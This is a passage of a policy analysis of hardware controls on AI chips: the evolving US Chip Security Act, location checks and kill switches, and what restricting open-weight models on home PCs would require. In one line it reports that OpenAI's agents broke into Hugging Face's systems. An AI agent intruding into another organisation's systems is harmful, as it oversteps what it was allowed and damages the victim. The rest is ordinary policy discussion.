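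Ordinary PCs have no counterpart to landmark servers, and a TPM might be too slow to work with them. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the possible distance from the server, and the TPM that Garrett timed took more than a second to do a simple task. A PC would probably need a faster component to respond to the server.

The guarantee processor has no PC counterpart either, since a TPM can't monitor or stop the work on the main processor. Nvidia's mining limit came closest, but it had no tamper-proof enclosure. PCs also lack one, and putting one around a PC's processor and memory would prevent owners from adding memory or repairing faults themselves.

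How strong the protection needs to be depends on who the attacker is. Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialist laboratory could defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be too expensive, and inspectors might find the damage. Neither argument applies to home PCs, because nobody inspects them for tampering and a person who wants to run one open-weight model may need to defeat the protection on only one graphics card.

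### Which chips the proposals cover

Petrie and Aarne aim their design at AI chips "running in massive data centers" because developers of the most advanced models need many of these chips and very few companies make them. One limitation that Petrie and colleagues list is that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI. For small-scale uses, they suggest a minimal rule that caps how many chips can work together.

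Avellar and Grunewald discuss chips under US export controls, and Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence only for data-centre GPUs. Monfared and colleagues write about powerful chips and large-scale infrastructure but do not set a minimum size.

Ansari addresses smaller systems most directly, citing research that found models well below the usual regulatory thresholds can be dangerous. According to the same research, lowering the thresholds on chip meters to catch such models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

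These are mostly practical reasons for leaving home computers out, and some of them may weaken. Ansari notes that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. If dangerous work came to need only a few chips, governments would have more reason to look beyond data centres, but they would lose much of what makes data centres practical to control, such as their few owners and buildings that inspectors can visit.

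## The Chip Security Act and the line between data-centre chips and personal computers

Most proposals for controlling AI chips exclude home computers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would put a similar exclusion into law. The bill's first version had no such exclusion and covered Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, but by June 2026 its House sponsor had rewritten it to leave them out.

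Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and eight members of the House of Representatives introduced their own version a week later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that, before exporting a chip, companies such as Nvidia would have to include technology to verify its location.

### Why the first draft covered gaming cards

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) identified products by export class, the code that determines which US export rules apply to them. It listed chips in class 3A090, computers in class 4A090, two related classes and any similar classes that replaced them.

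Since October 2023, membership of class 3A090 has depended mainly on a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

A chip that scores 4,800 or more belongs to the class whatever purpose its maker sells it for. Below 4,800, the rules exempt chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres.

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, performs about 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 330 × 16 = 5,280. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia responded to the rule with the RTX 4090 D, a slower card for China that performs about 294 trillion operations a second and scores about 4,700.

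The May 2025 bill therefore covered the RTX 4090 but not the RTX 4090 D. Class 4A090 includes computers that contain a chip over the limit, so the bill probably also covered a gaming PC with an RTX 4090. The bill would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on all these products before export, whether the product was a graphics card mailed to a gamer in Canada or a server shipped to Malaysia.

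The bill also let the Secretary keep a record of each exported product's location and "current end-user". For gaming cards, that would have amounted to a US government register of gamers in other countries. The sponsors probably did not intend this. They wanted to stop smuggling to China, and the export classes already listed the chips that smugglers wanted.

As a second stage after location checks, the bill gave the Commerce and Defense Departments a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Secretary would then have had to require, within another two years, any mechanism the study found appropriate. So about three years after the bill passed, the government could have ordered checks on what exported gaming cards were computing, without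 another vote in Congress.

### How the exclusion developed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, kept the export classes but let the Secretary narrow them to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". It did not oblige the Secretary to require the mechanisms on other exports, which left gaming cards to the Secretary's discretion.

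In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a new text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) removed most of that discretion by putting the exclusion into the definition of a covered chip.

| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Everything in the listed export classes | The same, unless the Secretary narrows the list | Only products designed or marketed for data centres |
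| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Ways to comply | Location verification | Audits, company certifications, signal delay or other methods | Much the same as in July 2025 |
| Study of workload verification | Required | Apparently deleted | Absent |
| Mechanisms that a later study supports | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary may require them |

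### Which limits are firm

The June amendment's definition of a covered integrated circuit excludes chips or products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also excludes central processing units, the main processors in PCs. The Secretary of Commerce would have to apply these exclusions and keep revising the list so that "only" data-centre products remain on it.

The drafting is slightly careless, because the exclusion defines a "covered integrated circuit" while the requirements apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". A lawyer could try to exploit the mismatch, but the instruction to limit the list to data-centre products makes the intention clear.

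The limits on kill switches and similar mechanisms are much weaker. They follow the words "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", which means the section does not require the Secretary to impose such mechanisms but leaves intact any power the Secretary may otherwise have to do so.

| Limit in the June 2026 text | Firm or not |
|---|---|
| No requirements for chips outside the data-centre category | Firm |
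| No requirements for central processing units | Firm |
| No kill switches, or geofencing that stops a chip working outside a permitted area | Only declines to direct |
| No location checks that need physical changes to hardware | Only declines to direct |
| No requirements for chips in the United States | Only declines to direct, but the powers to require mechanisms cover only exports and transfers abroad |

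A kill switch could still be required after the later studies, because the text does not ban one. The amendment orders the first study within two years and then one a year for three years. Each must consider ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The Secretary could then require the chosen method on exported data-centre chips, but Commerce would first have to consult the public and estimate the effect on performance and security. A court might also treat the kill-switch clause as evidence of what Congress wanted.

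Some supporters have overstated these limits. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of an AI safety group, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a draft that explicitly excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The July 2025 draft did neither, and the June 2026 text excludes consumer hardware but does not prohibit such features.

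The amendment gives the Secretary no power to require anything on a chip that stays in the United States, so the missing ban matters less to PC owners there than it might seem. American companies that run AI chips have more reason for concern, because a manufacturer would probably put the same firmware on the chips it sold at home and abroad. A mechanism meant for exports could then end up in American data centres even though no law required it there.

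### A line based on marketing

The June definition depends on what a product is for, regardless of its speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700, is exempt, and a future gaming card as fast as an H100 would be too. The export rules cover every chip that scores 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose, but the amendment has no such threshold.

The amendment's exemption benefits gamers, but it also leaves a gap that smugglers could use. In 2023, Chinese workshops were already taking RTX 4090 gaming cards apart and rebuilding them to fit in servers. The Commerce Department could still restrict exports of these cards under its other powers, which the amendment does not change, but it could not use the new law to require location checks on them.

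Nvidia's DGX Station is hard to classify because it is a desktop machine built around one of the company's data-centre chips. Officials would have to decide whether the law applies based on the chip's design or its intended use in a desktop. If a hobbyist in Germany put a used H100 in a home PC, the law would still cover it, because Nvidia designed the chip for data centres.

### From committee to the defence bill

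The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that this version had become too slow. Its first requirements were due after a year, and better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. Rehman also points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

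Huizenga's amendment softened the committee's wording further. The committee had required mechanisms that could detect diverted chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment requires them only to the extent that they are consistent with recommendations Commerce would first make to Congress. Under the amendment, the final rule "may" also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, a requirement that was mandatory in the committee's text.

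Sponsors of the Chip Security Act wanted it in the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Senate was set to add the Chip Security Act to its version of the defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which concern chip sales and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to putting "negative content about China" in the defence bill.

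On 3 December 2026, the chip bills cleared their main obstacle in the Senate when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for them for the first time (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill.

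As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law. Bloomberg had reported that the final defence package could appear within days, and its wording will determine whether the exclusion for gaming cards survives. A late change is possible. In 2025 Congress dropped a different chip measure from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The June text of the Chip Security Act covers far fewer chips than Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the Act implies. Warren, who supports all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Her description is closer to the May 2025 bill, though even that covered only chips in the listed classes.

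### Whether chip makers can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia was apparently more confident in private that chip tracking was feasible. In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, described his technical discussions with the company to MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

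Foster supports the bill, so his account needs some caution, but other evidence is consistent with it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia already requires many overseas cloud companies to run its location checks.

The two sides disagree partly about what the software has to achieve. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than catching a smuggler who controls the server. Trade associations wanted proof that the software works on a global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund replied that nobody could prove this while the industry opposed deployment. That is fair, although a large pilot would provide some of the evidence without a law.

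The objection is also weaker now that the bill has changed. The June text requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and it allows audits or company attestations instead of signals, so a data centre with no internet connection could comply.

Location may still be the wrong thing to check, because a location check would not detect remote use of a chip that is where it should be. Criticising the 2025 bill, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that a chip in a Singapore server might be part of an American company's cloud service or might be training a model for a Chinese shell company. Scott raised the same problem at a hearing on 3 December, citing reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

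Commerce has responded with separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia plans to apply to GPU servers worldwide, according to Martin. The AI Overwatch Act also addresses remote use. These measures require evidence of who is using a chip, which is more intrusive than evidence of where it is.

### Back doors and kill switches

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that a mechanism for tracking smuggled chips would also make legitimate chips a target for hackers. Hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in military or government systems, or disable them, and people could die if the disabled chips ran hospital equipment.

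The group compared the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access system the next year, and the government eventually abandoned the project.

The comparison with the Clipper chip suits a kill switch better than a location check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Clipper chip gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas location software would measure only how long a signal takes and could not reveal what a chip was computing. Any new software can have security flaws, but a flaw in a program that only answers timing requests should do less damage than one in a program that can switch the chip off.

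The Action Fund is less convincing on surveillance. It says location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June amendment, like the 2025 drafts, allows Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, and to make companies supply the information for it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI.

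On 31 July 2025, while the bill was still at an early stage, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and a few days later published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware."

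Nvidia had a commercial reason to be so firm, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can disable. Its security argument is still sound, because a secret command that can stop millions of chips is dangerous if someone steals it.

In the same statement, Nvidia accepted optional software features "controlled by the user" and distinguished them from back doors. Users have less of that control now that Nvidia's own monitoring software is compulsory for some customers.

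Nvidia has also limited its customers' hardware before. Its limit on cryptocurrency mining did "hinder the capability or functionality" of a product, in the bill's words, but it was not a kill switch, because nobody could trigger it remotely.

The company has changed its position on smuggling more openly. *To Track or Not to Track*, in The Wire China, reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China. At the December 2026 hearing, he conceded that people were smuggling computers containing them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His concession strengthens the case for checks on exported chips but does not settle how intrusive those checks should be.

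### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster has wanted stronger controls from the start. Before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters that he planned to have regulators write rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Later drafts left out this start-up restriction.

He intends to try again in 2027. According to Newsroom America, his next bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip could not connect until its licence had been verified. This would go well beyond tracking and is close to the expiring licences that researchers have proposed for AI chips.

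The law's effect on personal computers would depend on how Foster defined an advanced GPU. The June amendment's definition would exempt gaming cards, however fast they became. The export classes from May 2025 would cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, so people who bought those cards to play games might need a licence to use them.

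## What it would take to control AI models on personal computers

Controlling which AI models people run on their own computers would take a rule about the models themselves, because even licensing every fast graphics card would not limit which models its owner runs. For example, a government might decide that nobody may run Finch, a hypothetical open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on a personal computer without a permit, when thousands of people have already downloaded it. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to work out its answers.

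No government appears to have proposed using attestation to enforce a rule like this. PCs already contain some of the technology it would need, and the rest resembles what researchers have proposed for AI chips.

### Why a government might want the rule

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close a user's account. Nobody can do this for a model that users have downloaded, and those users can also remove its safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen training examples are enough to remove it.

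Hacking is currently the clearest concern. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

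Defenders can use the same models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The case for restricting Finch therefore depends on how much it would help attackers when defenders have models at least as good.

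### What fits on a home computer

The memory a model needs follows from a simple formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, Finch needs 60 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. People commonly compress models to 4 bits per parameter, with a small loss of quality. Finch then needs 15 GB and fits on a 24 GB card, with room left for the text it is processing. Real files are a little bigger because some parameters keep more bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model at 15 GB, while exactly 4 bits per parameter would give 13.5 GB.

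Computers can also run models that are larger than the graphics card's memory. *Alibaba’s latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a model with 57 billion parameters, which would take 28.5 GB at 4 bits. But 20 billion of them form a lookup table that can stay on the computer's SSD, so the model needs only 21 to 25 GB of ordinary and graphics memory combined. *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (Local Model Watch, 2026) reports a test that ran a 748-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090, using a large amount of ordinary memory as well. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) covers software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 GB of memory, though slowly.

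Such models are slow because the computer has to read every parameter it uses for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 40 GB per token. A laptop whose memory supplies 546 GB a second can therefore produce at most 14 tokens a second, and in practice produces 8 to 12. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion, so the same laptop produces 40 to 60 tokens a second with it.

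Improvements like this have made old hardware much more useful. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that ran at a usable speed on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The top score on one index of AI ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The scores are for uncompressed models, and compressed copies usually score one to three points lower.

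Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

| Open-weight models | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best of any size, general ability | 4 on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Best of any size, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Best of any size, hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Those that fit on one gaming card, general ability | 6 to 12 | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

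The last row matters most here, but is also the oldest and least certain. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on one 32 GB gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, so if Osman is right, home computers will be about two years behind on that measure. A government worried about something a closed model can do today should probably expect it on good gaming PCs within one to two years.

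### Recognising the model

The computer first has to detect that it is running the Finch model. Measured boot identifies a program by its cryptographic hash, and the same method can identify a file of model parameters, but only if the file is an exact copy of the original.

Ordinary compression changes the fingerprint. Suppose two of Finch's parameters are 0.731 and −0.248. A simple 4-bit format stores each as a whole number from −8 to 7, along with a scale to multiply them by. With a scale of 0.1, the file contains 7 and −2, which the computer reads back as 0.7 and −0.2. With a scale of 0.12, it contains 6 and −2, which the computer reads back as 0.72 and −0.24. Both copies would answer much as the original does, but their fingerprints would be completely different.

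A list of banned fingerprints would therefore need an entry for every version in circulation. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and its users were increasingly making modified versions of existing ones. This is the same problem Garrett identified with PC firmware, on a larger scale.

The check could instead compare the parameters themselves and look for a close match. The rule would then have to specify how different a copy must be to count as another model. It would also have to specify whether it covers models trained on Finch's answers, which might have most of Finch's abilities without sharing any of its parameters. To cover them, the government would have to define the restricted models by what they can do. Measuring that takes a long series of tests, which a PC could not run each time its owner opened a file.

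With a list of permitted models, nobody would need to track Finch's relatives. The computer would run only models with an accepted signature, much as Secure Boot does with boot loaders. But a student who trained a small model for a class would need somebody to approve it. The check would also have to distinguish language models from the neural networks inside games and photo editors. Watching the graphics card's activity would not be enough to do this, because the best classifier tested on gaming cards groups a chatbot's work with rendering.

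### Where the check would run

| Place | Who would write the check | What it could examine | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Microsoft, Apple or a Linux distribution | Files and running programs | Computers with a different operating system |
| Graphics driver | Usually the maker of the graphics chip | Work that programs send to the card | Models on the main processor |
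| Card firmware | The maker of the graphics chip | Commands and data that reach the card, under any operating system | Models on the main processor |

Windows would be the easiest place to start, because antivirus software already scans files there and Microsoft could deliver the check through its normal updates. But anyone can build a version of Linux without the check, so the government would have to stop PCs from starting unapproved operating systems or put the check below the operating system, in firmware or hardware.

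Nvidia's mining limit used both the driver and the card's firmware, and it worked whichever operating system the owner chose. For Finch, the graphics card would not be enough. Large models can also use ordinary memory and run partly on the central processing unit, and Apple's laptops have no separate graphics card. Full coverage would need the cooperation of Intel, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act excludes central processing units, among other products.

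### Protecting the check from the owner

The check would be of little use if the owner could remove it. The component containing it would have to accept only signed software, reject older versions and give the owner no way to add a key or switch the protection off. Most PCs now deliberately let the owner do both with Secure Boot.

Manufacturers know how to build locked computers, as Microsoft showed with Windows RT. The difficulty is that people who write drivers, build their own Linux kernels or study malware rely on changing the lowest levels of a PC, and a locked one would prevent that. Very few of them would have any interest in Finch.

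Running a language model means reading a file of numbers and doing arithmetic with them, which a Python script can do. To control models, even a locked operating system would have to restrict ordinary programming tools or examine what every script was calculating. Doctorow described this difficulty with general-purpose computers.

The protection would also have to last for years on machines that may never go online, where nobody could undo a mistake like Nvidia's faulty driver.

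### What a verifier could withhold

Even if all of this worked and a PC could accurately attest that the check was running, somebody would still need a reason to request the attestation and a way to act on the result.

A games publisher can refuse a match, and a bank can refuse a payment, to a PC that fails remote attestation. A person who has downloaded an AI model such as Finch already has everything needed to run it, so it will still answer questions if their PC fails attestation or never attempts it.

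One remedy would be to build graphics cards that could run Finch only with a permit, a signed message naming the model, the card and an expiry date. A researcher who wanted to study Finch would apply for a permit. Attestation would play a minor part, proving to the issuer that the request came from a genuine card. The card would then enforce the rule by itself, without sending out information about its owner.

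The card would need regular updates to recognise new versions of Finch, so there would also have to be an incentive to install them. An expiring licence, which Gomes and others have proposed for AI chips, would provide one.

Windows runs on more than a billion devices. If each renewed its licence every 90 days, the servers would handle about 11 million renewals a day, or 130 a second, which is a manageable load. But if one renewal in a thousand failed because of a fault, about 11,000 computers a day would slow down, and most households, unlike data centres, have no staff to deal with this. Anyone who controlled the renewal system, or broke into it, could also slow down a billion computers at once.

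The other remedy is for banks, shops and games to refuse any PC that does not attest to having the check, so that owners without it lose access to those services. Windows baseline protection already provides a way to send this attestation, but Microsoft would have to add a criterion for AI models, and a law might have to require companies to use it.

The rule would mostly penalize people it was not aimed at. Suppose 100,000 people run Finch without a permit, and 2% of a billion PCs cannot support the check because they are too old or run Linux. The rule would cut off 20 million PCs, about 200 for every person it was aimed at. It would also have no effect on a PC used only to run models, because the owner would not need that PC for banking or games.

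Publishers could encrypt the parameters of future models and release the key only to computers that attest. Gomes describes DistilLock, a research system that keeps a company's model inside a protected area on the user's own device. This approach resembles what film companies do, and it is probably the most natural use of attestation for AI on home computers. But a model locked this way would no longer be open-weight, and the method would not affect copies of Finch already in circulation.

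### Computers already in people's homes

Microsoft could send a check in the operating system to most Windows PCs within weeks. A check in a graphics card would need new firmware, which owners seldom install and would have good reason to avoid. The card might also lack protections to stop its owner from reversing the update.

If the rule covered only new machines and a tenth of today's PCs went out of use each year, half of them would still be running without the check after five years. Gomes considers a slow transition acceptable for data-centre chips and compares it to the phasing out of ozone-destroying chemicals, where old equipment stayed in use while new production met stricter standards. A slow transition is reasonable for the most advanced AI, because its developers keep buying the newest chips. It is poorly suited to home computers because, as the MacBook comparison showed, the same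 machine can run better models as it ages. The remaining unchecked PCs would therefore become more capable even as their number fell.

The number of owners makes every other difficulty worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centres with the computing power of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. There are probably hundreds or low thousands of sites above 10,000 worldwide, and inspectors could visit all of them in a year. If they visited 1,000 homes a day, they would need about 2,700 years to inspect a billion PCs.

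### What supporters of hardware limits propose

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. People who expect that outcome have about as strong a reason as possible to control every computer, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty stops well short of doing so.

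The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly so that hobbyists would not cross the limit by accident and partly because lower limits are harder to enforce. They accept that the limit might later have to fall to eight. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a similar limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024.

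Exceeding the treaty's limit would take 38 connected RTX 5090 gaming cards, as measured by their US export scores. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do 10²² training calculations in about a week. One RTX 5090 would need about nine months to do the same, and about 75 years to reach the banned level.

Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller numbers of chips, and the commentary limits this to sales of more computing power than one H100 provides. A single RTX 5090 falls below that threshold. Scher and colleagues considered requiring every such sale to be registered but decided against it.

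They also accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose parameters are already public. The draft would limit how much further training anyone could give those models, but would still let PC owners run them.

Scher and colleagues worry about home computers mainly because of future advances in training methods. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. A limit of 16 H100s would then have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. During the fourth year, it would drop below the power of one RTX 5090. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at that point, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so."

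They propose restricting the research that makes training cheaper. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could watch the researchers rather than the public. This would severely restrict a small group, and it would work only if almost every country took part. But it is a more practical way to keep home computers out of the system than checking a billion machines.

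The treaty would not solve the problem of Finch, because it controls training and Finch is already trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, with "more invasive measures." They give this as a reason to stop earlier.

Few other proposals come close to covering home computers. The first draft of the Chip Security Act covered exported gaming cards, but the checks it would have required immediately were on the cards' location. Gomes wants attestation in "all newly manufactured AI accelerators" but does not make clear whether that includes gaming cards. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that even the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for hacking risks covered only some closed models and did not yet include open ones.

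### Whether restriction would backfire

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative moves the risk to where it is harder to oversee. Most countries lack the chips to train a leading model, so downloading one is their main way to have AI that they control. If governments cut off access to these models, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign services and smuggled chips.

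His evidence supports part of this. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on valuable hardware. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But those employees were breaking workplace rules to use services that were legal and easy to reach, so the survey is weak evidence of what would happen if a government restricted a downloadable model.

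Gomes would leave the models open and put the safeguards in hardware, starting with three rules. Large training runs would leave a signed record, the most capable models could run only as registered copies, and chips would have to check in periodically or lose some of their functions.

This would not cover much of the activity he describes as a problem. He points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware without any monitoring. His rules for training runs and the most capable models would not affect most of these people. The periodic check-ins could cover them only if governments extended the scheme to ordinary PCs, which would raise all the difficulties Finch describes.

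Gomes cites a warning that governments could use such controls to shut down activity they find inconvenient, and that surveillance systems tend to spread to new purposes. To guard against abuse, he would require several independent authorities to approve any restriction, keep public records of each one, make the rules expire unless renewed, and give civil-society groups a formal role in oversight. These safeguards would make it harder for one government to misuse the system, but an owner who disagreed with all of the authorities would still have no way to refuse.

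As home computers run more capable models, a limit on computing power has to keep falling, and a list of restricted models has to keep growing. A government could instead use the lag to prepare. In the Firefox test, the attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and browser makers can shorten that delay without restricting what PCs can run. Scher and colleagues doubt that preparation will always be enough, and cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack takes few resources and defence is too difficult. The argument for controlling home computers is therefore much stronger for a model that could help someone make such a weapon than for one that finds software flaws.

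### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are moving to limit government restrictions on computing. Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", a term it defines broadly enough to include hardware, software and machine learning. Any state or local restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, meaning one of the highest order that less restrictive means cannot achieve.

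If Montana itself adopted the Finch rule, the rule would have to meet that test. A ban on one model might pass if there were good evidence that the model helped people make biological weapons. A requirement for every PC in the state to contain a locked checking system would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored, because nearly all the affected owners would never have run Finch.

The act has two large gaps. It does not override federal law, so Congress could impose the rule on Montana. It also restricts only state and local government, so Microsoft could still add an AI criterion to its baseline, and a bank could refuse PCs that failed it.

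Other states have not yet followed. New Hampshire would have been the second state with such a law, according to *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* by ALEC Action, a group that campaigns for limited government. But the bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would set a similar test, has come out of a House committee.
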